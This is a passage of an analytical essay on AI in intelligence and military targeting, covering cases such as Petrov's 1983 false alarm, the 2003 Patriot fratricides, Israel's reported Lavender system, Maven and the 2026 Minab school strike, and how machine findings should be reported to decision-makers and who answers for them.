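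Edmondson, a senior analyst at the US Office of Naval Intelligence, writes about digital systems more broadly in *Judgment Under Tempo*, a 2026 essay for the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence. He argues that platforms that reward speed and legibility can gradually make deeper understanding and restraint harder to sustain, though nobody intends this and it rarely causes immediate errors. The incident with the quick AI figure is an example of the pressure he describes. But if the damage rarely appears as an error, a run of good assessments is not evidence against his theory, and its supporters need another way to show that understanding has declined.

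An agency could test whether its analysts are getting worse at catching errors by planting false findings among the real ones and counting how many they catch. It could compare analysts who have always worked with AI against others who spend part of each month doing the work by hand. If one group catches 60 per cent of the false findings and the other 45 per cent, the agency would need to plant about 170 in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, or eight or nine per analyst with 20 analysts in each group.

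Planted errors would also give analysts practice at spotting mistakes, which they rarely get with a good system. Someone who reviews ten findings a day from a system that is wrong once in 200 sees a real error about once a month. Two planted errors a week would raise that to nine or ten a month. The agency would have to remove the planted errors before anyone outside the exercise read them, and it could plant only the kinds of error it could already imagine.

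## Military warning and targeting under time pressure

A missile strike is irreversible, unlike a planted error in a report, which an agency can remove before anyone relies on it. Air defence crews and commanders sometimes have only minutes, or less than a minute, to judge whether a machine's finding is true. Waiting also carries risks, because an incoming missile may hit its target or a mobile launcher may drive away before they act.

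### What a delay costs and what it saves

Suppose a system identifies a building as a weapons store, and a commander can strike now or wait for a check. Let p be the chance that the finding is right, D the value lost through the delay if it is, C the harm done by a wrong strike, and q the chance that the check exposes a wrong finding. If the check never rejects a true finding and costs nothing except time, waiting is better than striking at once when

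(1 − p) × q × C > p × D

Suppose p, the probability that a strike would be correct, is 90 per cent. A correct strike is worth 10 units, a wrong one does 40 units of harm, and the check catches half of all mistakes. Waiting for the check then prevents 2 units of harm on average, so the commander should wait unless the delay would reduce the value of a correct strike by more than about 2.2 units, or a fifth. The commander should therefore wait if the target is a building that will still be there next week, since the delay loses almost nothing, but act at once if a missile is about to land, since the delay would lose the strike's entire value.

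Irreversibility affects the decision through C. A government that wrongly freezes a company's account can release the money and pay compensation, but it can't undo a death. A missed target can also be lost for good, so irreversibility does not always favour waiting. The source of the deadline also matters a great deal. In the first two cases below, the deadline came from the speed of an approaching object, or what looked like one, while in the later cases it came largely from the pace an army had chosen.

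### Petrov and the five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, computers at a Soviet early-warning centre south of Moscow reported that the United States had launched a ballistic missile, and then four more. The system rated the warning as highly reliable. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, had to tell his superiors whether an attack was under way. Three weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people, and relations with Washington were very bad.

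A missile from the United States would take about half an hour to arrive. Soviet ground radars could confirm an attack only once the missiles had risen above the horizon, which would use up much of that time. Petrov told the BBC in 2013 that another group of operators had told him they saw no missiles, but his instructions gave priority to the computer. No rule limited how long he could think, but he knew that any delay would leave the Soviet leaders less time.

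Petrov reported a malfunction because he expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, knew the system was new, and thought the warning had passed through its verification stages suspiciously fast. He then had to wait, and after about 23 minutes no missiles had landed. Investigators concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket engine flames.

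His argument from the number of missiles was good. If a real attack had a 1 in 100 chance of starting with so few, and a malfunction had a 1 in 2 chance of showing so few, then the number multiplied the odds of a malfunction over an attack by 50. Someone who had thought the two equally likely would now put the chance of a malfunction at 98 per cent. But this was a plausibility test, like the one that led Israeli officers to dismiss Hamas's attack plan in 2023, and it would also have dismissed a small, real strike aimed at the Soviet leadership.

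Waiting was also less harmful than the half-hour deadline suggests. The Soviet Union could not have intercepted most incoming missiles, so an earlier warning would have saved few cities. It would mainly have helped the leadership retaliate before losing its own missiles. That mattered to Soviet planners, but a mistaken launch would have started a nuclear war.

Petrov could not launch anything himself, and his superiors might have doubted the warning too, so nobody knows what would have happened if he had passed it on. Most of the detail comes from what he recalled many years later. He said he had put the odds that the warning was real at about even.

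### The Patriot losses of 2003

On 23 March 2003, a few days into the invasion of Iraq, the computer of a US Patriot air defence battery in Kuwait classified an approaching object as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The crew sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire, according to the British defence ministry's summary of its inquiry. They fired and destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to base, killing both airmen, Kevin Main and David Williams.

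The British inquiry found several faults besides the Tornado's failure to identify itself. The computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were too broad and not tailored to the threat from Iraq. The crew had been trained to recognise threats but not false alarms, and the battery lacked the communications equipment that would have given it a wider picture. The inquiry also thought that if the crew had held fire, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed. But if the target had been a real missile, waiting could have killed the crew.

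On 2 April Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet and killed its pilot, Nathan White. This time the system had reported a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, describes in *Army of None* (2018) how the officer in charge ordered the launchers brought to readiness but did not order them to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready, while the people involved believed they could still decide whether to fire.

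In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. Patriots had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, apparently with success. During the same weeks coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,500 for each missile. Patriots shot down two of these aircraft, about one for every 20,000 sorties, but those two made up 18 per cent of the 11 objects in this count that Patriots fired at. Friendly aircraft so outnumbered missiles that even a low error rate made a substantial share of the targets friendly, and a search for couriers faces the same base-rate problem.

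The board found that the system operated largely automatically and that the army had trained crews to trust its software. It wanted more human supervision. More supervision might have saved the Hornet, but the operators who killed the Tornado's crew had looked at the screen, sent a query and decided to fire. They had one minute and no second source, so they had little means of checking what the screen showed. A radio link to another unit would have helped more than a second person looking at the same symbol.

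### Two accounts of Lavender

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) describes an Israeli system that identified suspected militants in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The report, published in the Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 Magazine, relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. According to them, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how closely they resembled known militants. Its list held as many as 37,000 people at one point, according to a summary of the report in Fortune (2024), which could not verify the claims. The Lieber Institute at West Point, also citing +972, dates the 37,000 names to the first six weeks of the war.

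Analysts could have examined the intelligence behind a name, but the officers said that early in the war the army did not require them to do this or to ask why the machine had chosen someone. One of them normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just long enough to make sure the target was male, according to the passage that Longreads (2024) reproduces. Common Dreams, a US news site, quotes the same officer, whom Abraham calls "B.", as saying he had "zero added value" apart from giving a stamp of approval.

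The Israeli military rejects much of this. Its statement, published by The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), says that the military uses no AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It describes Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of operatives the army may attack. It also says that directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law, and require commanders to weigh the expected military advantage of each strike against the likely harm to civilians.

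The two accounts of checking may both be accurate, since the army's statement describes what the directives require and the officers describe what they did. But the accounts conflict on what Lavender is. A database can hold scores, but a program that scores strangers by their resemblance to militants is making predictions, even if the army calls it a database. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a post on an international law blog, compares the two accounts and asks whether there was a second stage of vetting after the machine's. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, argues that the evidence points more to speed than to accuracy, but accepts that outsiders cannot settle the claims without access to the systems.

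No one has published a record of who the people on Lavender's list really were. Abraham's sources said the army approved wide use of the list after analysts checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found about 90 per cent of them correct. That would be the share of flags that were correct, not the hit rate, which is the share of all militants that the system flagged.

### The arithmetic of approval

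If the 90 per cent accuracy figure is right, a list of 37,000 names contains about 3,700 people who did not belong on it. The army did not attack everyone on the list, so this is not a count of wrongful deaths. The estimate is also imprecise. If the sample held 300 names and 30 were wrong, the true number of wrong names on the list could be from roughly 2,500 to 5,000.

The true error rate could be higher still if the people who checked the sample defined "militant" too loosely. According to Fortune's summary, the data used to train Lavender included some Palestinian civil defence workers. Checkers who also counted such workers as militants would have marked those errors as correct identifications.

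The time needed to review the whole list depends on how long each name takes:

| Time per name | Total hours | Working years for one analyst | Analysts needed to finish in six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 5 minutes | 3,083 | 1.6 | 7 |
| 1 hour | 37,000 | 19.5 | 74 |
| 8 hours | 296,000 | 156 | 588 |

The table assumes a working year of 1,900 hours, and 12-hour days with no days off during the six weeks. Spending an hour on each name would have taken one person nearly 20 years, but 74 people could have done it in the time that the list reportedly took to grow. That is a lot of analysts to spare in a war, but an army could have found them for decisions about whom to kill. Spending only 20 seconds on each name was more a result of the army's choices about staff and priorities than of time limits set by the enemy.

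The officers did face one real deadline, since a man at home tonight may be gone tomorrow. But an army creates much of its own time pressure if it also waits until the last minutes to examine whether he is a militant. That answer seldom changes overnight, so analysts could examine it before anyone goes looking for him and leave only his location until the end.

A 20-second approval checks only the target's sex, but that can expose a mistake. The officers mentioned phones that had passed to other people, and a woman's voice on a phone that supposedly belonged to a male fighter is a sign that something is wrong. If a fifth of the 3,700 wrong names belonged to women, removing them would leave 2,960 wrong names among 36,260, and the error rate would fall from 10 per cent to about 8.

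For the men who remain, the approval is not evidence of whether they are militants. An officer cannot tell whether a man is a militant in 20 seconds without opening the evidence, and if he approves nearly every man, he is about as likely to approve an innocent man as a fighter. His approval therefore shouldn't raise anyone's confidence in the finding. It may even do harm if someone later reads "approved by an intelligence officer" and assumes that the officer had examined the case.

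### Maven in the war with Iran

The US military's main targeting software is the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a map that combines drone video, satellite images, radar and intercepted signals. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources. Computer-vision programs draw a yellow box around each possible target. In the same program, a user can confirm or reject the label, compare available aircraft by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch its effects. Users can also query the data in ordinary language through language models.

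Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. CSIS calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. The first day's total averages one target every 86 seconds, but this does not measure how long anyone spent reviewing each target, because many people work at once and planners had chosen many of the sites years earlier.

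Staff time per target would be a better measure, but the Pentagon has not published how many people reviewed targets in Iran. An earlier series of exercises allows a rough estimate. Using Maven, an army corps with about 20 people on targeting matched the performance of the best targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000. If 20 people worked on 1,000 targets for 24 hours without a break, each target would get about 29 minutes of one person's time for everything, including choosing the weapon. With 2,000 people, each target would get 48 hours.

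Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, writes that Central Command keeps a list of fixed targets compiled over decades, which military lawyers scrutinise. Reviewers look at each target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice an anomaly, they commonly send it to be examined more closely by software that compares old and new images. Pentagon officials insist that Maven neither selects nor removes targets by itself.

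Accounts of the AI's role differ. The Decoder, a technology news site, cites reports that Anthropic's model Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. According to The New York Times (2026), Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. The accounts may differ partly in wording, since a point of interest becomes a target when an officer accepts it.

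Figures for Maven's accuracy are scarce and old. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent. The programs have probably improved a great deal since. CSIS judges that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but it does not give the error rates from actual use needed to support that claim.

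### The case for speed

Commanders have good reasons to want speed. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said that AI tools let US leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". A mobile missile launcher may fire and leave within minutes, and each one that escapes can kill people the next day. Striking quickly and repeatedly also gives the enemy less chance to repair its defences. A defender who insisted on a long review of every incoming missile would give up engagements like Patriot's nine.

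Slow analysis isn't necessarily careful. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch, and some of it was never seen. Drew Cukor, the marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, recalled that people had spent 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. He probably didn't mean the figures literally, but they illustrate the strongest argument for AI systems like Maven, which is that they give analysts more time to think.

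Software that saves analysts time may not give them more time to think about each target. Suppose an analyst covers three targets in a ten-hour shift and spends 3 per cent of it on analysis, or six minutes per target. If software cuts data gathering to half the shift, she could spend 100 minutes on each target. If her commander gives her 30 targets instead, she has ten minutes for each, which is still more than before, but nearly all the time saved has gone into increasing the number of strikes.

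A more accurate system can also hit more wrong targets if it leads to more strikes. If the share of wrong targets falls from 5 per cent to 1 per cent while strikes rise from 1,300 to 13,000, wrong strikes double from 65 to 130. A commander might still defend this by arguing that the strikes achieved ten times as much or shortened the war, but the lower error rate alone would not justify it.

### The school at Minab

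On the first day of the war, a US missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a United Nations mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. Other counts exceed 170, and most of the dead were children.

The site had once been part of a military compound, and US military databases still listed it as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, although it had become a school years before. Sources disagree about how Maven used the entry. Albergotti's sources, who were former officers and people familiar with parts of the campaign, blamed the people who compiled the target list, not AI. Klare describes a preliminary military assessment that the school had ended up on an AI-generated list without adequate human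 supervision, but he considers AI's role unclear. In October, EconoTimes cited a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site. These accounts may be consistent if planners listed the compound long ago and Maven later ranked it highly based on that outdated entry.

There had been years to check the site. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and Iranian business listings included the school. An analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019. According to the Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder summarises, nobody involved in the targeting saw the note because the computer systems were not connected. In the last day or two, reviewers could still have compared current images with old ones or searched the internet. Albergotti could not establish whether anyone had asked for the closer examination.

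The known fault at Minab was an out-of-date database entry. Even a perfect image classifier would have found a building where the database listed one, so Maven's 60 per cent accuracy at recognising objects, often quoted after the strike, is largely irrelevant. A person or a program needed to check how old the entry was. Petrov's satellites and the Patriot radars, by contrast, had current data that the machines misclassified, and better recognition could have prevented those false alarms.

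The AI may still have contributed. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI quickly turned faulty intelligence, which it had not necessarily created, into an operational decision, with fewer opportunities to verify it. This is plausible and would explain why an error that had been on file for years without causing harm became deadly on the first day, but there is still little evidence for it. A planner with a paper list could have struck the same building, and nobody has shown that the reviewers had less time because of Maven.

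The Pentagon's investigation might settle this. The Associated Press (2026) reported in July that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit, but the government had released no findings after more than 120 days. In mid-October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the investigation was nearly finished but would not be published until after 3 November at the earliest. David Petraeus, a retired general, said later that month that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, but that does not show what the person had looked at.

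Central Command has meanwhile changed its procedures. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, drawing on Bloomberg, describes dozens of changes to Maven, which can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Planners also use more public information and must refresh old targets more thoroughly before a strike. These changes are sensible, and they use AI to check people's work. But Maven still cannot correct the official databases. If it flags a school and nobody updates the entry, a planner using another system may later find the building still listed as a military facility.

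### What commitments to human judgement require

The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main rule on autonomy in weapons, requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate", so the level can vary with the weapon and the situation. The directive also requires rigorous testing under realistic conditions, controls that trained operators can readily understand, and, for some weapons, approval by senior officials before development and again before use. Certain human-supervised defensive systems, such as those that protect bases from sudden missile attacks, do not need this approval.

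Most of this concerns validating the weapon, and the directive does not require operators to check each target. Because the directive covers weapons, it may not apply to a program that only recommends targets for people to strike with ordinary missiles, even though the recommendation determines where the missile goes.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Thorbecke quotes China's account that AI should stay "always under human control" and Trump's remark that some "joint guardrails" were needed. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) that no written statement released after the talks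 contained that agreement. Neither government explained what human involvement requires.

Promises of human involvement rule out a machine that kills with nobody in charge, but they do not require anyone to check a finding. An officer who approves a name after 20 seconds is involved, and so was the Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado. By most accounts, people also approved the target at Minab. A government could keep such a promise and still repeat each of these mistakes.

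In *Trust in AI*, a RUSI paper on military command, Balis and O'Neill (2022) had already called "meaningful human control" inadequate, because more oversight of the technology will not prevent its misuse. They want commanders to consider a system's purpose, inputs, process and outputs, and above all the organisation around it. The Minab case supports their concern with inputs and the organisation, which were the sources of the old entry and the unread note. Their doubts about adding control are less convincing if control includes looking at the evidence.

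The law of war comes closer to requiring a check. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is not civilian. The United States and Israel have not ratified the protocol, but both accept a duty to take feasible precautions. Orenstein (2026), in *When Intelligence Fails*, argues that approving a strike on a fixed site without current, verified intelligence is itself a breach of Article 57, at least where the attacker was free to observe the site. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) likewise treats the outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions.

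Because the duty is to do what is "feasible", it depends on the time available. A Patriot crew with one minute can send a query and look at the object's course. Planners who have had a building on a list for ten years can do far more, and a busy first day of war does not excuse a failure to check it earlier. A rule could require the file on every fixed target to show when someone last confirmed what the building was used for, and from what evidence. For the school at Minab, an accurate file would have shown that the last confirmation was at least several years old.

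## Reporting machine findings to decision-makers, and who answers for them

A date in a target file helps only if the person who orders the strike sees it. Ministers and senior officials are even further from the evidence than a targeting officer. They seldom see the AI system or its data, so what they know about a finding depends on how an analyst words it.

### How British officials reacted to AI findings

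Hughes and colleagues studied such readers for the Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ between June 2023 and January 2024. Thirty analysts, assessment staff and other officials took part in interviews and focus groups. In a separate exercise, 16 senior officials responded to a fictional election security crisis in which some of the intelligence came from an imaginary but technically plausible classifier.

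The officials questioned the AI findings much harder than they usually question intelligence. All of them were uncomfortable with a model nobody could interpret, and they wanted other sources to confirm its output. They trusted AI more to identify events than causes. They thought its findings could start an investigation but could not by themselves justify high-stakes action.

The distinction between events and causes is a reasonable rough guide, but whether a person can examine the evidence matters more. If a classifier flags 400 accounts for posting the same message within a minute, an analyst can look at the posts. Those posts may contain no evidence for or against a finding that a foreign government ordered them. But nobody can check the claim that two trading companies belong to one network, even though it is not about causes.

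This was one exercise with 16 people, and Hughes and colleagues warn that participants may have behaved differently because they knew researchers were watching. Officials with technical knowledge also led the discussion, and another participant admitted knowing too little about AI to "feel confident enough to make a decision". A minister with ten minutes and no researchers watching might be less careful, or might ignore the finding.

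### Layers of detail

Hughes and colleagues propose writing the assessment for readers with no technical background and providing a technical annex on the system's performance and limitations on request. They also propose that experts offer a short, optional briefing before high-stakes meetings.

To put technical measurements into plain words, the analyst would first reduce error rates and information about the training data to two measures, the model's accuracy and its consistency over time. She would then combine these into a single "statistical confidence" rating, which would help her choose the words for likelihood and confidence in the assessment.

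A single rating can hide the number the reader most needs, which is the share of flags that are true. The imaginary system that searched 10 million people for an arms network classified 99.9 per cent of them correctly. If it did equally well in every test, it would earn the highest possible rating, yet fewer than one in 100 of its flags was true. An analyst who turned that rating into "highly likely" would be giving the minister a probability of 80 to 90 per cent when the real one was below 1 per cent. The share of true flags is one of the measurements Hughes and colleagues start from, and the analyst should keep it separate from the rating all the way to the minister.

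They don't want analysts to mention every use of AI. If a program only helped to confirm a source, mentioning it might distract the reader or give the program too much weight. But if the main judgement would not hold without the AI finding, the reader needs to know. They asked PHIA, which sets Britain's analytic standards, to set the threshold for mentioning AI and to write standard terms for its limitations.

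The chair of the Joint Intelligence Committee and the director of GCHQ welcomed the study in a foreword. But PHIA's 2025 standards contain no specific rule for AI, so they include neither the threshold nor the standard terms. The agencies may have adopted some of the proposals in classified guidance.

### Probability and confidence

Both the US and British standards separate the probability of a judgement from confidence in its basis. A machine's record makes the difference easy to calculate. Suppose the agency has resolved ten links that one program made between companies, and seven were right. For a second program, it has resolved 1,000 links, and 700 were right. Either record suggests a 70 per cent chance that the next link is true, which US analysts would call "likely".

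The first record is much weaker, because the program's true success rate could be from about 35 to 93 per cent, compared with about 67 to 73 per cent for the second. If the next three links from each program turn out to be false, the first program's rate falls to 54 per cent, or a "roughly even chance", while the second's hardly changes. An official who can wait a week has more reason to wait with the first program, since a little more evidence could change the answer.

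A long track record does not guarantee high confidence, because the new case may differ from the old ones or the target may have planted the data. The score a classifier attaches to its own output does not measure confidence in this sense either. A program can score a decoy at 0.98 as a real launcher because it looks exactly like the launchers in its training images.

Blasch, Sung and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Strategies for National Security and Safety Standards*, proposed standard wording for machine output. The first sentence would give the probability of a result and its sources, and the second would give confidence in the judgement as a percentage. Putting probability and confidence in separate sentences follows the US directive. Giving confidence as a percentage is a mistake, though, because a reader who sees "70 per cent likely" followed by "60 per cent confidence"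 may multiply them or remember the wrong one. "Low confidence" is vaguer, but readers will not mistake it for the probability that the companies are fronts.

### One finding written three ways

Suppose the program that linked the two trading companies has made 40 earlier links that the agency later resolved, and 24 were right. Analysts cannot check the new link and have no other evidence about the companies. They could report it in any of these ways:

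- *As fact.* "Companies A and B are fronts for one weapons-buying network."
- *As a scored estimate.* "Companies A and B are likely to be fronts for one weapons-buying network. We have low confidence in this judgement. It rests on an automated search of intercepted messages that analysts could not check. Of 40 earlier links that we were able to resolve, 24 were right."
- *As a lead.* "An automated search suggests a link between companies A and B. We have made no judgement about it. We have asked a partner service for customs records and expect an answer on Monday."

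The first version states the claim clearly but leaves out everything a minister would need to doubt it, including the machine's role and the 40 per cent chance of error. It can also mislead other analysts. If one of them cites it in a second report, the agency will appear to have two sources for the link, much as Curveball's stories became 100 reports.

With the scored estimate, the minister can compare the probability with the harm a mistake would do. If the 80 per cent threshold from the earlier detention example also applied to seizing the cargo, 60 per cent would not be enough, though it might justify a safety inspection that delayed the ship. But the estimate is less precise than it looks. With only 40 cases, the true rate could be from about 43 to 75 per cent. The resolved cases were probably the easier ones, since careful networks are harder to expose. The analyst also chose the word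 "fronts" for what may have been only a pattern of shared contacts in the data.

The lead contains no claim that the analysts cannot support. But it also omits the program's track record, so the minister cannot tell whether the lead has a 60 per cent chance of being true or a 1 per cent chance. An answer on Monday will come too late if the ship leaves tonight. Some readers will assume that the agency had good reason to mention the companies, and will treat the lead as an accusation.

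When a relevant record exists and the decision cannot wait, the scored estimate is the best of the three options. Without a record, the analyst would have to invent the number, so reporting the link as a lead is more honest. There is no good case for reporting it as fact.

### Products made without human hands

In April 2026, deputy director Michael Ellis disclosed the CIA's first AI-generated report, which reportedly had no human author. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, citing Politico, called it "fully autonomous". Neither Semafor nor Defense One reported its subject or whether an officer read it before it circulated.

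Whether an officer has read a summary matters more than who wrote it. An officer who opened every source cited in a machine-written summary could vouch for the summary without having written any of it.

Ellis expects AI "coworkers" in all the agency's analytic platforms within two years. He said that AI would not "do the thinking for our analysts" but would help draft key judgements, which is a large part of an analyst's thinking. Hughes and colleagues warn that an early AI report of an imminent attack could influence a decision-maker even after human analysts had judged the risk to be lower. A drafted judgement could have the same effect on the analyst reviewing it.

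NGA, the US imagery agency, labels its automated products. In Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*, Frank Whitworth, NGA's director at the time, described a template that puts the words "machine-generated GEOINT" around each one. A grid shows which steps were automated, such as interpreting the image or only sending out the result, and software fills in the label from the product's information. Whitworth wanted commanders and the president to know what was automated so that they could ask more questions. He added that a person may still need to double-check products used for targeting, warning and navigation safety.

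As Whitworth described it, the label covers how NGA made a product, which is different from how often such products are right. An automatic count of aircraft on an open runway and an automatic identification of a camouflaged launcher could carry the same label. Blasch and colleagues had suggested something closer to the nutritional information on food, with percentages for uncertainty, confidence and completeness. It would also include an F score, which combines the hit rate with the share of flags that are true:

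F = 2 × true flags ÷ (all flags + all real cases)

The fishing-boat classifier flagged 65 boats and caught 16 of the 20 smugglers, which gives it an F score of 0.38. Blasch and colleagues would take the score from a standard test scenario. If half the boats in that test were smugglers, the same classifier would score 0.86, only because smugglers were more common. A label should therefore give the score for the waters where the coastguard uses the classifier, or at least the base rate of smugglers in the test.

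### The rules in 2026

US rules on reporting AI findings are spread over several documents. The analytic standards still do not mention AI, though an amendment now requires annual training in the standards. The stated purpose of ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (Intelligence Community Directive 505, January 2025) is to set policy for governing and managing the AI that agencies develop, buy or use.

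Another ODNI standard does cover how officers should cite AI-generated reporting and AI services, including classifiers and generative models, Federal News Network reports. It applies to open-source intelligence and to publicly or commercially available information, according to MeriTalk's *ODNI unveils new open source data AI services guidelines*. A machine's summary of foreign newspapers would fall under this standard, but a pattern a machine found in intercepted messages apparently would not.

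The Senate Intelligence Committee (2026) included a section on clearly labelling AI outputs used in targeting in its May authorisation bill, S.4615. Other sections concern AI standards, reports on novel uses and a review of how the agencies use AI to support targeting. These sections would bind the agencies only if Congress enacted them. Labelling would not have revealed the main known fault at Minab, which was an old database entry rather than an AI output.

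Labels also depend on someone knowing that AI was involved, and McMahon warns that the analyst may not know. Software that records each automated step, as NGA's does for its own products, is more reliable than an analyst's memory.

### Who should answer for a wrong finding

McMahon wants analysts to be responsible for their assessments. He proposes adding a paragraph to the US directive requiring analysts who use generative AI to rely on their own independent judgement and to be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. Having to defend a judgement gives analysts a reason to examine it first. McMahon worries that people let the tool's judgement replace their own, as many did in the studies of office workers he cites.

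One objection is that nobody can answer for reasoning they cannot see. If the program linked the two companies because it had merged the records of two men, the analyst may have had no way to find out. Blaming her would be unfair, and it would not prevent the next mistake, because her replacement could not have found the error either. Managers could also buy a poor system, set impossible deadlines and hold the analyst responsible for the results.

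The objection is right about the program's reasoning, but the analyst can explain her own decisions about whether to include the finding, how to word it, whether to ask for the error rate and how hard to look for other evidence. McMahon's rule would also require her to explain the evidence for the judgement itself. She could not do that if an opaque finding were her only evidence, so in practice the rule would keep such findings out of assessments. It works better as a restriction on what analysts may use than as a way of deciding who is to blame.

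Responsibility could instead fall on the official who approved the system or on the person who chose to act. Each controls something different:

| Person | Controls | Can answer for | May have no way to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Whether and how to report the finding | Wording, stated confidence, search for other evidence | Why the system made this link |
| Official who approved the system | Testing, threshold and permitted uses | Whether the error rates were sound | Whether this link is true |
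| Decision-maker | The action | Weighing the harm of a mistake, asking questions | Whatever the report left out |

Suppose the police raid both companies and find only tractors. If the approving official accepted a test on cases the program was trained on, that official deserves most of the blame. If the analyst deleted "low confidence" to make the report more readable, most of the blame is hers. A minister who read the full estimate and ordered the raid anyway, when waiting until Monday would have lost nothing, should answer for that choice.

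But all three might have done their jobs well. A finding with a 60 per cent chance of being true is false four times in ten, and the raid may still have been a reasonable risk. Then nobody deserves blame, but the government should still compensate the companies, and someone has to add the failure to the program's record. An agency may neglect both tasks if it looks only for someone to blame.

Dividing responsibility makes it easier for each person to blame the others. To limit this, the agency can state who approved the system and for what purpose before anyone uses it, then record who released each report and who acted on it.

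Blanchard and Taddeo (2023) reviewed 131 texts for *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence for Intelligence Analysis*. They recommend using models that people can interpret and auditing the system, the decisions it informs and the organisation that uses it. For the audits, they favour a 40-item protocol that assigns each requirement to whoever is best placed to confirm it, whether top management, the product owner, the project manager or the data scientist. These people can answer for the system, but an agency would have to add analysts and decision-makers to the list before it could trace responsibility for a particular finding.

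Blanchard and Taddeo also cite a proposal by Vogel and colleagues to protect analysts whom an agency unfairly holds accountable for an algorithm's bias. Such protection would be valuable even if responsibilities were perfectly defined, because after a failure the most junior person is often the easiest to blame.

Officials who approve a commercial system may lack information too. Just Security's *Harnessing the Transformative Potential of AI in Intelligence Analysis* argues that intelligence professionals must understand the training data, biases and failure modes of the algorithms they rely on, but companies want to protect their intellectual property. An official who cannot get this information can still refuse the system or restrict it to generating leads. The supplier's secrecy is a poor excuse for an official who approves it for more than that.

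### Secrecy and outside oversight

The people discussed so far who might answer for a mistake all work for the government or its suppliers. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues that AI makes it harder for anyone else to hold them to account. Her book describes a "double black box", which she discusses in a podcast, *The Double Black Box* (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025). The outer box is the secrecy around national security work, and the inner one is the AI system whose workings people cannot understand.

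Just Security's *The Double Black Box* explains how AI makes classified work even harder to oversee. Overseers try to make sure the government acts lawfully and effectively and can justify what it does. They already struggle to discover unlawful conduct, and with AI they must also work out whether the use of a particular tool complies with the law. AI also makes it harder for them to judge whether a policy was a good one.

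Secrecy is especially harmful here because it removes the usual substitutes for understanding a system. Outside researchers can test a medical program on their own patients, and a patient it harms can complain. But the owner of a trading company may never learn that an algorithm led the bank to freeze its account. Even the journalist Ahmad Zaidan, who learned of his SKYNET score from leaked slides, could not find out in court how the government had used it.

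A review in Lawfare, a national security law publication, notes that others had already pointed out the problem of secrecy combined with opacity, but credits Deeks with showing in detail how the combination impedes accountability. Her book also includes two encouraging cases in which public objections led an agency to change its AI plans, though people can object only to plans they have heard about.

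Blanchard and Taddeo propose an independent body that would assess whether each use of AI was justified. It would keep its assessments confidential but tell the public who its members are and, in general terms, how the agencies use AI. It would also share accountability with the agencies for misuse. Sharing accountability could backfire, because overseers who will share the blame for a misuse have a reason not to find it. It would be safer for one body to approve systems and another to investigate failures.

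Some of the secrecy is necessary, since smugglers who knew exactly what a program looked for could evade detection. But legislators and inspectors with security clearances can see what is kept from the public, and they can do useful work without understanding how a neural network reaches its findings. They can ask for its error rates, the findings that analysts rejected and the reports that went to ministers.

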